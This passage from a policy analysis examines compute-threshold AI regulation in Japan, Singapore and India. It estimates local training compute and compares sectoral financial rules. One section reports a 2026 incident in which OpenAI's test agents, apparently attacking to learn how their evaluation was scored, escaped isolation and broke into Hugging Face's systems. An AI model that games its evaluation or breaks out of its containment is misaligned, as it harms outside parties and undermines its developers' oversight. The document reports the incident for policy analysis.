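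The argument that a trigger would burden local companies conflicts with the argument that it would not cover any of them. If no Japanese, Singaporean or Indian company trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, a trigger at that level would place almost no direct burden on them beyond a short calculation before a large training run. If some do, the trigger would cover domestic developers and would no longer be pointless.

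A government can still make both arguments if it claims that a trigger would be useless now and harmful later. It can also argue that a trigger would do indirect harm by making investors nervous or keeping foreign companies away. The strength of these arguments depends partly on how far local developers are from the threshold.

### How much compute local models have used

PLaMo-100B is a Japanese model whose developer trained it from scratch and published the numbers needed for an estimate. Abe, Chubachi and colleagues (2024), in *PLaMo-100B*, describe a model with 100 billion parameters, which they trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly English and Japanese text with support from a government programme. The usual formula gives:

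6 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 12% of the European threshold, and about a seventeenth of the unofficial estimate for GPT-4 that Japanese officials cited in 2024.

India's Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, trained its 105-billion-parameter model from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. It did so entirely in India, on computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only part of the network. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the model's public description, gives 10.3 billion active parameters, so the estimate is:

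6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Sarvam's training compute was about 7% of the threshold. Using all 105 billion parameters in the formula would give 7.6 × 10^24 and wrongly put Sarvam close to the threshold.

AI Singapore, the national AI programme, takes finished foreign models and trains them further on Southeast Asian languages, so most of the computation takes place outside Singapore. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and AI Singapore trained it on another 33.5 billion tokens. This added about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of the threshold. The smaller model has 3 billion active parameters, but AI Singapore trained it on 150 billion tokens, which took slightly more compute, 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

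The hardware figures provide a check. AI Singapore trained the larger model on 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for 187 hours. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips could have performed only 2.1 × 10^22 operations even at full speed throughout. This excludes post-training, in which AI Singapore used a stronger model to correct SEA-LION's own answers.

Nvidia would separately report the compute it used to train the base model. With 12 billion active parameters, Nvidia would have needed about 139 trillion tokens to pass 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times as many as Sarvam used for any model in this release, so the base model was probably under the threshold too.

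AI Singapore has used more compute in the past, so national developers do not necessarily use more with each generation. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on another Southeast Asian model, reports that AI Singapore built an earlier SEA-LION version by training a Google Gemma model on about 500 billion more tokens. If this was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, this training used 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, thirty times the figure for the newer release.

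Japan has other candidates for its largest training run. The National Institute of Informatics says it trained its LLM-jp-4 models from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens and plans larger models by March 2027. Training the 8-billion-parameter version took an estimated 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

According to a project summary from the supercomputer operator ABCI, another public institute, NICT, has built a 208-billion-parameter model using 12 terabytes of Japanese text. The summary gives no token count, but a Japanese character normally takes three bytes, so the text has about 4 trillion characters. If every character were a separate token, and NICT trained a dense model on the text once, training would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Tokens usually cover more than one character, which would lower the figure, while repeated passes or extra English text would raise it. NICT may well have used more compute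 than the PLaMo team, but it probably stayed below the threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| Sarvam 105B | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | 7% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8 billion | 12 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 6% |
| Earlier SEA-LION on Gemma, added training only | 27 billion (assumed) | 500 billion | 8.1 × 10^22 | 0.8% |
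| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, added training only | 12 billion | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.02% |

The formula leaves out some compute that European law can count, such as that used to generate artificial training data, into which Sarvam put considerable effort. But to reach the threshold, Sarvam would have had to use more than twelve times as much compute on this as on the main run. Reused parameters are harder to account for. Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that performs about as well as the earlier PLaMo-100B, partly because its developers pruned larger models and reused their parameters. Its own training may appear to have needed little compute only because much of the work was done in training an earlier model. A regulator would need a rule about whether to add that earlier training to the total.

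Even so, a trigger at 10^25 FLOP would have placed no direct duties on the developers of the models in the table, so the second premise of the innovation-cost argument is false for these models.

### How long the gap could last

A developer with enough chips can increase training compute tenfold from one model to the next, so past models are a poor guide to future ones. The time each country's clusters would need to perform 10^25 operations is a better guide.

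India has planned a cluster of 3,000 next-generation GPUs. Assume that each chip performs 10^15 useful operations per second and that all of them work on one training run without interruption:

10^25 ÷ (3,000 × 10^15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 39 days

The assumed speed is optimistic but reasonable. When Abe and colleagues trained PLaMo-100B on H100 chips, they measured 540 trillion operations per second for each chip, about 27% of its theoretical speed for the low-precision arithmetic they used. To reach the assumed speed, a newer chip would need to run a little less than twice as fast. If it only matched the speed they measured, the Indian cluster would need 71 days.

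Sarvam may already have had enough hardware to reach the threshold. According to Nvidia, its training used more than 4,096 H100s. At half their peak speed, the rate in the European Commission's sample calculation, such a cluster would reach the threshold in 57 days. But mixture-of-experts models can use chips much less efficiently. AI Singapore's figures imply that its larger model trained at only about 11% of peak speed, and at that rate Sarvam's cluster would need about 250 days. Reaching the threshold might therefore have occupied the company's main cluster for most of a year.

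At a company event on 30 July 2026, Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, announced plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch on 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, according to Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months*. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Kumar expects training to take three to four months. If the whole cluster spent that time on one run, it would perform roughly 8 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is about the level of the Californian and South Korean thresholds.

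The model's design suggests a much lower number. If its active parameters also grow tenfold, to 103 billion, training on 12 trillion tokens would take 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 16 trillion would take 9.9 × 10^24, and 17 trillion would pass the European threshold. If Sarvam activates only 30 billion parameters for each token, training on 16 trillion tokens would take less than 3 × 10^24. The months of cluster time may also include experiments and restarts that a regulator wouldn't count. This model could be India's first to cross the threshold, but that depends on design choices Sarvam has not announced.

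The timing is also uncertain. In October Kumar said that the model should be out in February 2027, but that Sarvam was still setting up the cluster (Mint, *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million*, 2026). The same article reports that BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by IIT Bombay, is building a model of the same size. If either project proceeds as planned, Indian companies could be near the threshold at about the time parliament considers an AI bill.

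Japan has the hardware too. ABCI 3.0, the public supercomputer on which the National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-4, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. At half its peak speed, it would take about 38 days to perform 10^25 operations, though researchers from many institutions share it. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) describes a venture that plans to build a much larger cluster, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The venture has 44 investors, including Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda, and the cluster is due to start operating in June 2028.

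| Cluster | Chips | Assumed operations per second per chip | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Singapore's chips for SEA-LION v4.8 | 32 | 4.9 × 10^14 | 20 years |
| Sarvam's 2026 training cluster | 4,096 | 4.9 × 10^14 | 57 days |
| India's planned public cluster | 3,000 | 10^15 | 39 days |
| Japan's ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 4.9 × 10^14 | 38 days |
| Sarvam's planned cluster | 10,000 | 10^15 | 12 days |
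| Noetra's planned cluster | about 27,500 | 10^15 | 4 days |

Noetra wants models that can run robots and other machines, and it may train many small ones. But The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*, which appears to describe the same venture at an earlier stage, reports a goal of about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade. It also reports that about a trillion yen ($6.7 billion) of public money should go into Japanese AI development over five years. The government is funding an effort to bring Japan to the frontier.

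National chip totals are less informative. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) counts more than 38,000 GPUs available through the IndiaAI Mission. A month later Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the IT ministry, put India's total at around 62,000. *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that he expects the country to need 100,000 to 200,000 if 100 to 200 million people start using AI services. Singh was talking mostly about running finished models for those users, which adds nothing to anyone's training compute. And the 38,000 chips are spread across several data centres, so they can't simply be pooled for a single training run.

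Singapore's national programme, by contrast, has little reason to approach the threshold. With about a week of extra training, *SEA-LION-v4.8* raised the larger model's overall score on a test of Southeast Asian languages from 49.30 to 63.44, and post-training contributed to this gain. Its developers present it as a way to improve regional abilities without building a new foundation model. As long as Singapore can get good foreign models to adapt, the second premise of the absence argument may hold there for years, but it could fail within months in India and by about 2028 in Japan.

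### What a trigger would cost a local company

The size of the burden matters once a domestic company can cross the threshold. Neither the Japanese study group nor the Indian committee estimated the cost of that burden, which would vary greatly with the duties attached to the trigger.

A few staff could fill in a simple notification form in days. The full set of European duties is harder to meet, because evaluating a model for systemic risks and protecting it against theft require specialists whom a start-up may not employ.

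If the full duties cost $2 million for a company's first covered model, a figure assumed purely for illustration, they would add about 1% to the cost of Sarvam's trillion-parameter model. Mint reports that the model will cost $150 million to $200 million for data, compute and research together. For a company that only just crosses the compute threshold, the same $2 million would equal over a quarter of the cost of chip rental, which Heim and Koessler estimate at $7 million.

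A government that subsidises training heavily could push a fairly small company over a compute threshold meant for large ones. The IndiaAI Mission offers GPUs at 65 rupees an hour, which the Press Information Bureau describes as nearly a third of the global average cost. If that price bought H100s running at half their peak speed, 10^25 operations would take 5.6 million chip-hours and cost about 365 million rupees, or roughly $4 million. A government in this position could raise the threshold or pay for the safety tests as well as the chips.

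A trigger at 10^25 FLOP would leave almost every Indian AI company unaffected, including the many that build products on other companies' models. The Press Information Bureau counts over 200,000 start-ups in India and estimates that nearly 90% use AI in some form, though this loose estimate could include a company with a simple chatbot. In the first two phases of the IndiaAI Mission, officials chose only 12 organisations from more than 500 proposals to build Indian models, and Mint names two that are working at the trillion-parameter scale.

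For those companies, the effect on adoption would have to come through their suppliers. The adoption figures that Japan's study group used show little sign of such an effect. Americans were about five times as likely as people in Japan to use generative AI, although the United States had Biden's compute-based reporting rule until January 2025 and Japan had no trigger. The two countries differ in language, work habits and much else, so these survey results can't isolate the effect of a rule. They do show that having no trigger was not enough to make people in Japan use AI, and that much wider use was possible under a light reporting rule.

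The Indian government has argued that safety measures help adoption. In the foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Krishnan warned that without robust trust and safety measures, the country's work on infrastructure and applications might impede adoption. The first of the guidelines' seven principles also links trust to adoption. This argument conflicts with the idea of a simple trade-off between safety duties and growth, but it doesn't show that people would trust AI more if developers filed forms with the ministry.

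India's guidelines also encourage smaller, resource-efficient models, which a training-compute trigger would not cover. Sarvam already runs its voice agents and its assistant on models far below the threshold. A company that only wants to serve Indian users in their own languages may never need to train a model above it.

### Investors and future growth

Investors who expect a company's duties to grow as it grows may value it less or ask it to train abroad, even before it reaches the threshold. This concern fits Sarvam's position, since Kumar has said the company must show revenue from its other products to raise money on good terms.

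The prospect of regulation did not stop Sarvam, the Indian company most exposed to it, from pursuing a trillion-parameter model. Sarvam announced the model three months after the press reported plans for an Indian legal framework for AI companies, and was still going ahead in late November, after the IT minister had called for a law. This is weak evidence that regulation does not deter developers, because nobody knows how much more money Sarvam could have raised without the prospect of regulation, or whether other founders gave up earlier. The proposals were also vague, and investors may react differently once they can read the actual duties.

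A numerical threshold may worry investors less than the alternatives. An investor can calculate that a planned run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below a 10^25 trigger, but can't do the same for a rule on "high-risk" models that officials will define later. However, companies may design around the number. In the tenfold example above, Sarvam could stay just below the European threshold by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. The country would get a slightly weaker model, and the regulator wouldn't be notified. A company gives up little by doing this when its planned run is close to the threshold, but much more when it wants to train well beyond it.

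The innovation-cost argument is still a reason to be careful about the duties and the level of the threshold, but there is little reason in it to reject notification or a threshold that works only as a first filter, which Heim and Koessler propose.

### Foreign developers

The first premise of the absence argument assumes that only domestic developers matter, but a model trained in California can harm a person in Osaka or Chennai. This weakness would remain even if no local company ever reached the threshold. Large Japanese companies increasingly rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, according to The Decoder. In India, Sarvam sells access to its own models and to open-weight models from Google and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI.

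For the next year or more, a trigger in any of the three countries would therefore mainly bind foreign developers whose models residents use. Japan's 2024 draft law reflected this, since it was motivated mainly by concern about what the government could learn about foreign models. On this view, the lack of domestic frontier developers even makes a trigger easier to adopt, because the direct costs fall on large companies abroad and few local firms have a reason to lobby against it.

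It is harder to know whether a foreign company would comply. A developer with no office or staff in the country can ignore a letter from that country's government. Even for a company that pays local fines, the amounts may be small. The maximum fine reported for Japan's planned law is less than a tenth of the estimated chip rental for a training run at the threshold. Losing access to Singapore's market of about six million people would also cost a developer less than losing access to India's.

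Governments have other leverage, since they can buy only from developers that comply and can act against companies' local property. In India, for example, the Press Information Bureau lists a $15 billion Google AI hub in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon data centre in Maharashtra. But a government that wants this investment may hesitate to threaten it, so these assets also give the companies influence.

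When an Indian company hosts a Chinese model on servers in India, the government can also regulate the host without reaching the developer. It could require hosts to offer only models whose developers have reported their training compute. This would work for paid services but would not stop people from downloading an open model and running it themselves. It would also impose a cost on Indian hosting companies, which revives part of the innovation-cost argument, and the compute estimates for local models don't address that part.

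Members of Japan's working group warned that if the law can't be enforced abroad, it will burden only domestic companies. Under a 10^25 threshold, that burden would currently be close to zero. It would become a disadvantage once a company like Noetra trained a covered model while a foreign rival selling to the same customers ignored the law.

Foreign developers might also respond by staying out of the country or releasing their models there later than elsewhere. Probably the most serious indirect harm would be to local companies that depend on the newest models. How serious it is would depend on what the rules require. A notice sent before training starts need not delay a release months later. A requirement that officials test every model before launch, which India is reported to be considering, could delay each release, especially if the country has few people able to do the tests.

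The extra work would also be small for a developer that already reports elsewhere. A company that has sent the European Commission its compute estimate could send nearly the same document to Tokyo if Japan used the same threshold and counting method, so it would have little reason to leave the Japanese market over the requirement. It would have more reason to leave if each country created its own threshold, form and definition of training compute. Fear of delayed releases is therefore partly an argument for copying an existing trigger.

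Researchers could look for evidence in Europe by comparing the release dates of large models there with those in Japan, Singapore and India, before and after the AI Act's duties began in August 2025. They would have to separate the Act's effect from that of European privacy and competition law, which can also delay a product. Countries can also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to their own rules. The American order barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, and Kumar argued that India needs its own models because Chinese developers might close theirs.

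A more persuasive form of the absence argument is that other governments already regulate the largest developers. If the EU and California make these developers assess their models, people in Singapore benefit from the resulting safeguards without a Singaporean law. This is true of improvements built into the model but less true of information, because a notice to Brussels does not automatically reach Singapore, and a foreign regulator has no duty to ask about Singapore's hospitals or power grid.

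Language is another reason for local checks. *SEA-LION-v4.8* notes that gains on English-centred tests do not necessarily carry over to Southeast Asian languages. Safety training could have the same problem, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Tamil or Khmer. Sarvam AI prepared safety data on India-specific risks for its own models. A foreign developer may not do this unless someone asks, and a government that doesn't know a model is coming has little time to ask before people start using it.

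## Regulating uses instead of models

The main idea behind regulating uses instead of models is that a government can supervise the banks, hospitals and power companies that use a model, even if it first heard of the model from the news. AI does harm when somebody uses it, for example to decide who gets a loan. The regulator of that field understands the activity better than a general AI office would. It can already inspect companies and order changes, so the country needs no separate law on models. India's 2025 guidelines made this the general approach, and officials in Japan and Singapore rely on parts of the same argument.

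ASIFMA (2026), a trade association whose roughly 150 members include banks and asset managers in Asia, told Singapore's central bank that risk depends on how a firm uses AI, how heavily it relies on it and what a failure would do. A simple model that affects clients can therefore be riskier than a complex one that only staff use. On this view, training compute is irrelevant to risk. A small credit model that takes minutes to train can do far more harm, by unfairly refusing thousands of people, than a 10^26 FLOP model used to correct spelling.

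Finance is a favourable test of the argument because financial regulators have expert staff and strong powers. Any weakness there is likely to be worse in fields with weaker regulators.

### A lender with a foreign model

A lender might pay for access to a large American model. The model reads each loan application and the attached documents, then recommends approval or refusal, and an employee decides. The lender cannot see the model's parameters or most of its training data.

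In Singapore, the lender would follow the guidelines on AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) describes what MAS expects. The lender would list the system in an inventory, with its approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. It would then assess the risk, considering what would happen if the AI performed badly and how much autonomy the AI has. Credit decisions have a large effect on customers, so they need strict controls, including safeguards against discriminatory refusals.

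If the lender used the same model only to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings, a basic policy, such as a ban on entering client information, would be enough. Only the use changes what the lender has to do, because the training compute is the same in both cases.

MAS holds the lender accountable even though another company built the model. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), a lender that cannot keep the risks of an outside AI service within its own limits should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the date by which oversight and risk management systems should be in place, and 7 October 2028 for controls over the whole life of an AI system, such as testing and monitoring.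 The later date also applies to controls on outside providers, which matter most for a foreign model, so the lender has two years to prepare them.

These are supervisory expectations, so a lender commits no offence by departing from them, but MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it judges the firm's overall risk. MAS can also issue binding notices. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the draft guidelines built on existing MAS frameworks for technology risk, outsourcing and model risk, so much of the lender's work would extend procedures it already has.

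India reached a similar position in more steps. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) came from an eight-member committee of academics, officials, a lawyer and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India. Four members, Balaraman Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh, Abhishek Singh and Rahul Matthan, also helped write the national guidelines that followed three months later. The committee made 26 recommendations. Under these, our lender's board would approve an AI policy, and the lender would extend its product approvals, audits and incident reports to cover AI and tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

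The committee wanted regulators to be more lenient about compliance for low-risk AI, partly because AI could help people without a credit history borrow. It also treated compute as something to supply, recommending shared computing power along with Indian models built for finance.

The committee's report is not binding, but the Reserve Bank has since turned some of its ideas into guidance for lenders. *RBI propose norms to manage AI/ML related risks for regulated entities* (Jain, 2026) reports that a June 2026 draft would have required a board-approved framework for every model. The draft also provided for tests with abnormal inputs and attempted manipulation. The final version of 3 December is looser. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* quotes the Reserve Bank describing it as "in the nature of Guidance", with no deadline. Lenders may adapt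 the principles to their size and risks, and in exceptional circumstances may start using a model before validating it.

The Reserve Bank kept the lender responsible for outside models. If the American developer discloses too little, the lender must identify the resulting risks and find ways to reduce them. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) adds that the lender should arrange independent validation even if the developer supplies its own certificate. EconoTimes reports that the board's risk committee approves high-risk models, while Kumari's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a committee of senior managers does.

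Kumari also explains that a lender can validate a model it cannot look inside by comparing its outputs with benchmarks set in advance, running it on past cases, and checking whether its answers are stable. Suppose our lender gives the model the original applications for 10,000 old loans, 600 of which ended in default, without the outcomes. The model recommends approving 8,000, of which 320 defaulted, and refusing 2,000, of which 280 defaulted. The default rate is 4% in the first group and 14% in the second, so the recommendations carry information about risk.

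The lender then submits the same applications with small changes in wording. If 500 recommendations change, 5% of applicants could gain or lose a loan because of how they phrased a letter. That might justify restricting the model to summarising documents.

Lenders know that these tests show little about applicants they used to refuse, because the old loans went only to people they had accepted. The tests also do not show whether the same model could help someone break into the lender's computers, since nobody reviewing loan decisions would ask it to.

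Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) took a lighter approach in its *AI Discussion Paper* of March 2025, which discussed how existing law applies to AI in finance and invited comments but created no new duties. The agency also warned that firms that avoid AI may struggle to offer good services in the long run. Our lender would follow existing rules on customers, personal data and outsourcing. If it were one of the largest banks, it would also follow the FSA's 2021 principles on model risk, which cover models bought from vendors.

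The FSA has strong powers to back up this mild paper. Under the Banking Act, it can demand reports from a bank, inspect it and order it to improve. Where necessary, it can also demand reports from companies that do outsourced work for the bank. Whether it could get reports from the American developer would depend on the contract and on the developer's willingness to answer a Japanese regulator.

| | Singapore | India | Japan |
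|---|---|---|---|
| Document | MAS guidelines, October 2026 | Reserve Bank guidance, December 2026 | FSA discussion paper, March 2025 |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | Guidance | Basis for discussion |
| Deadline | October 2027 and October 2028 | None | None |
| Who answers for an outside model | The lender | The lender | The lender, under existing law |
| New duties on the model's developer | None | None | None |

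All three documents are soft law, but they carry more weight than a voluntary framework for model developers. A lender needs its licence and deals with its regulator every year, so it has good reason to meet expectations that no court would enforce. A company that trains frontier models holds no such licence in any of the three countries, so officials cannot get the same result with equally mild guidance for developers.

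### What the lender cannot control

The lender's responsibility affects the developer only through their contract. A large bank may be able to insist on test results and advance notice of changes, but a small lender usually accepts the standard terms or goes elsewhere.

ASIFMA told MAS that its members know little about the training data of outside models and that suppliers often change AI products without telling them. It wanted notification rules to focus on general-purpose AI providers that contract directly with firms. It also wanted providers to remain accountable for whatever they control, and proposed talks on how to divide responsibility. These requests are hard to reconcile with the association's claim that risk comes from use rather than the model. If a developer can make every lender's system worse by changing the model, some of the risk comes from the developer, and the lenders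 are badly placed to manage it.

The financial regulators also consider more than use. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines (2025) proposed judging AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The Reserve Bank's risk tiers include complexity as one factor. Most ASIFMA members objected that complexity is a poor guide to real harm and becomes outdated as technology changes, which is similar to the Japanese officials' complaint about model size. Complexity is not the same as training compute, and neither regulator attached a number to it. But both accepted that a property of a model can justify extra care before anyone has seen the model cause harm.

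Sector regulators could also learn about models from the lenders they supervise. By comparing many institutions' AI inventories, MAS might find that most depend on the same foreign model, so that one bad update could disrupt lending across the country. An individual lender would not notice this. But MAS would learn of the dependence only after the institutions had chosen the model, and it could act only on the institutions.

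### An incident during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

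This case is difficult for the use-based argument because the harm came from a test. No bank or hospital had deployed the agents, so sector regulators had no supervised company to act through. The victim was a technology company, outside closely supervised fields such as finance and health.

None of the three countries was responsible for OpenAI's test, but we can ask what each could have done if a developer had planned the same test there.

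In Singapore, MAS could have told banks to protect themselves or stop using the developer's products, but it does not supervise AI laboratories. The national AI safety institute could have examined the agents only with the developer's consent. The Cyber Security Agency is the best candidate, because the Cybersecurity Act of 2018 lets its officials investigate threats as well as completed attacks. They might have been able to question the developer in advance, but only if they had known about the test and recognised it as a threat.

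India's best candidate is CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. The Information Technology Act lets it demand information from companies and give them directions, and this power is broad enough that the agency may be able to use it before a break-in. But the developer had no duty to tell CERT-In about a planned test, and the agency does not routinely supervise AI developers. The Reserve Bank would have had no role unless the agents attacked a lender.

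Japanese officials would have had less authority to act. The investigation power in the AI Promotion Act is meant for cases where someone has already suffered an infringement, and the developer could have ignored any advice. The bill the government outlined in November 2026 would give officials more authority, though it mainly concerns services offered to people in Japan.

If the developer had run the test in California, as a foreign company would, the agencies would have found all these powers harder to use. They could have protected likely victims at home but could not easily have inspected the laboratory.

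A compute trigger might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI could have sent a notification about the model and then run exactly the same test. The EU already had a trigger, with duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, when the attack happened, about three weeks before the Commission gained its power to impose fines. A trigger would have helped only if it led officials who could judge the answers to ask how the developer contains agents during testing. Still, it would have given someone a reason to ask about containment, which is its advantage over sectoral rules.

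Sector regulators can still reduce the damage from such attacks. In July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore set up a taskforce on cyber risks from frontier models, as The Business Times reports. Better security makes banks harder to break into, whether the attack comes from a criminal or a badly contained test. This defence works best in sectors with an active regulator and money to spend on security, and it does not change the developer's behaviour.

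### Criminal, cybersecurity and liability law

Defenders of the use-based approach can reply that existing laws apply to laboratories. Breaking into a computer is a crime in all three countries, operators of important systems have security duties, and victims can sue.

Criminal law fits best when a person uses a model to attack somebody. Singapore's Computer Misuse Act, India's Information Technology Act and Japan's law against unauthorised computer access all cover such a person, however large the model. These laws are less suited to an accident in which AI agents break out of a test and into an outside company's systems. Prosecutors generally have to show that a person acted knowingly or dishonestly, and an AI agent cannot stand trial. If the developer's staff meant the agents to stay inside the test, it would be very hard to prove that anyone intended the break-in, though another offence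 might cover carelessness.

Cybersecurity law places most of its duties on the organisation that runs the computers. India's six-hour reporting rule, for example, would apply to the victim of an attack. Such reports help officials warn others and trace the attacker, but officials would not learn from them about a dangerous test that has not yet gone wrong.

Liability is the better reply, because it can influence a developer before any damage occurs. Suppose a planned test has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage to other companies. If the developer expects to pay for all of it, the expected cost is $5 million, and it should be willing to spend up to that amount to prevent the accident, even if no official understands the test or has written a rule about it.

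The incentive shrinks when victims cannot prove their case. If they win only half the time, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million. A victim of an AI attack has to find out who was responsible and what precautions the developer failed to take, but the developer holds most of the records. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI identified its own agents and published a report, but a less open company might have said nothing. A victim in Chennai or Osaka would also have to sue a foreign company or enforce a judgment abroad.

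Liability works least well for the largest dangers. If a model could cause $100 billion of damage and its developer could pay at most $20 billion, the developer has no financial reason to take the other $80 billion into account. Compensation also cannot undo deaths from an attack on a power grid or hospital. For activities with such risks, governments usually add insurance requirements, inspections or safety rules to the right to sue.

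These laws therefore cover much of what sectoral rules miss, particularly deliberate misuse and losses of ordinary size. But they do little to inform a government in advance, and they depend on evidence that a reporting duty would help preserve.

### Numbers in other digital laws

All three governments use numerical thresholds to assign legal duties in other parts of the digital economy. India's clearest example is its 2021 rules for online platforms, under which a social media company with at least 5 million registered users in India becomes a "significant social media intermediary". It must appoint a compliance officer and a complaints officer who live in India, and publish monthly reports on complaints. The ministry, MeitY, set the threshold in a separate notification, so it can change it without rewriting the rules. It can also impose the same duties on a smaller platform that creates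 a material risk of significant harm. The EU's rule for frontier models works similarly, with a threshold that settles most cases and a power to designate other models.

MeitY set another numerical threshold in November 2025, the month it published the AI guidelines. Under its new data protection rules, online shops and social networks with at least 20 million registered users in India will generally have to erase the personal data of people who have been inactive for three years. Officials who wanted to avoid burdening small companies with AI rules were thus using thresholds to spare small companies from other rules.

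Japan regulates large online marketplaces and app stores under a 2020 law on the transparency and fairness of digital platforms. The government can designate a marketplace with annual sales in Japan of at least 300 billion yen, or an app store with at least 200 billion yen. Designated companies disclose their terms to the businesses that sell through them and report each year to the economy ministry, which publishes an assessment. The 2024 draft law for AI developers similarly combined designation, regular reports and public review. Japan's newer law on competition in smartphone software applies to companies whose operating systems, app stores, browsers or search engines have at least 40 million monthly users.

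Singapore's best example is its data protection law, under which a data breach triggers a duty to report. An organisation must tell the privacy regulator within three days of concluding that a breach affects 500 or more people. It must also report smaller breaches that are likely to cause significant harm.

| Rule | What the government counts | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, social media | Registered users in India | 5 million | Local officers and monthly reports |
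| India, data retention | Registered users in India | 20 million | Erasure after three inactive years |
| Japan, online marketplaces | Annual sales in Japan | 300 billion yen | Disclosure and annual reports |
| Japan, smartphone software | Monthly users in Japan | 40 million | Competition duties |
| Singapore, data breaches | People affected | 500 | Notification within three days |

The governments accepted crude thresholds for user numbers and data leaks because such thresholds let a company tell whether a rule applies to it. A platform with 5.1 million users is not clearly more dangerous than one with 4.9 million, and a leak of 499 medical files may do more harm than a leak of 10,000 email addresses. A general dislike of numbers therefore cannot explain the missing compute triggers, and neither can the crudeness of compute as a proxy for risk on its own.

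The thresholds these governments do use are a better clue. Each one in the table measures users, sales or victims, which are closely tied to the people the law protects. Training compute is an input that a developer has often bought in another country before anyone has used the model. A ministry used to asking how many residents a service reaches may see no reason to track computation in a foreign data centre.

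There is some direct evidence that Japanese officials prefer to count reach, since the bill outlined in November 2026 would reportedly take account of users in Japan as well as performance. Officials in India and Singapore have not explained why they left compute out, so their preference for counting reach is inferred from other laws.

A threshold based on each model's number of users would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a model in testing may have no users. The government could count the company's users instead. ChatGPT has far more than 5 million users in India, so a company-wide threshold of 5 million would cover OpenAI, and the law could then impose duties on its internal tests as well as its products. That threshold would still not cover a laboratory that trains a very capable model before offering anything to the public.

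## Does training compute measure risk well enough?

A compute threshold applies to any laboratory with a large enough training run, even one with no customers yet. This helps a government only if training compute is a reasonable guide to danger. Researchers, companies and Japanese officials have questioned whether it is. Most of their technical objections are sound, but they are much stronger against some uses of a threshold than others.

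### Who has voiced the doubt

Japan's AI Strategy Team questioned in May 2024 whether training compute measures risk well enough. The AI Strategy Council and its study group raised the same doubt in their interim report, in both the December 2024 draft and the final version of 4 February 2025. They wrote that developers had generally expected general-purpose models to improve with more training data and parameters, but that some recent models performed well regardless of the scale of their training data.

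The group thus questioned whether compute predicts performance, but did not address whether high performance is dangerous. It named no model as an example and gave no figures. In the provisional English translation of the draft, AI Strategic Council / AI Institutional Study Group's *Interim Report (Tentative)*, the sentence on foreign thresholds follows a call to study which types of model cause risk and whom they affect. The group also endorsed technological neutrality, the principle that regulation should not force or favour a specific technology. A critic could argue that compute thresholds conflict with this principle because they suit only AI that improves with more training, but the group did not make that argument.

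In the consultation on the draft, the AI Governance Association agreed with the officials. According to the summary by AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, the association wanted any regulation to consider a model's use and the confidentiality of its training data as well as its size. Officials gave the same reply to this comment and to those from JEITA and Meta in favour of international consistency, saying they had noted the opinion and expected it to inform later policy.

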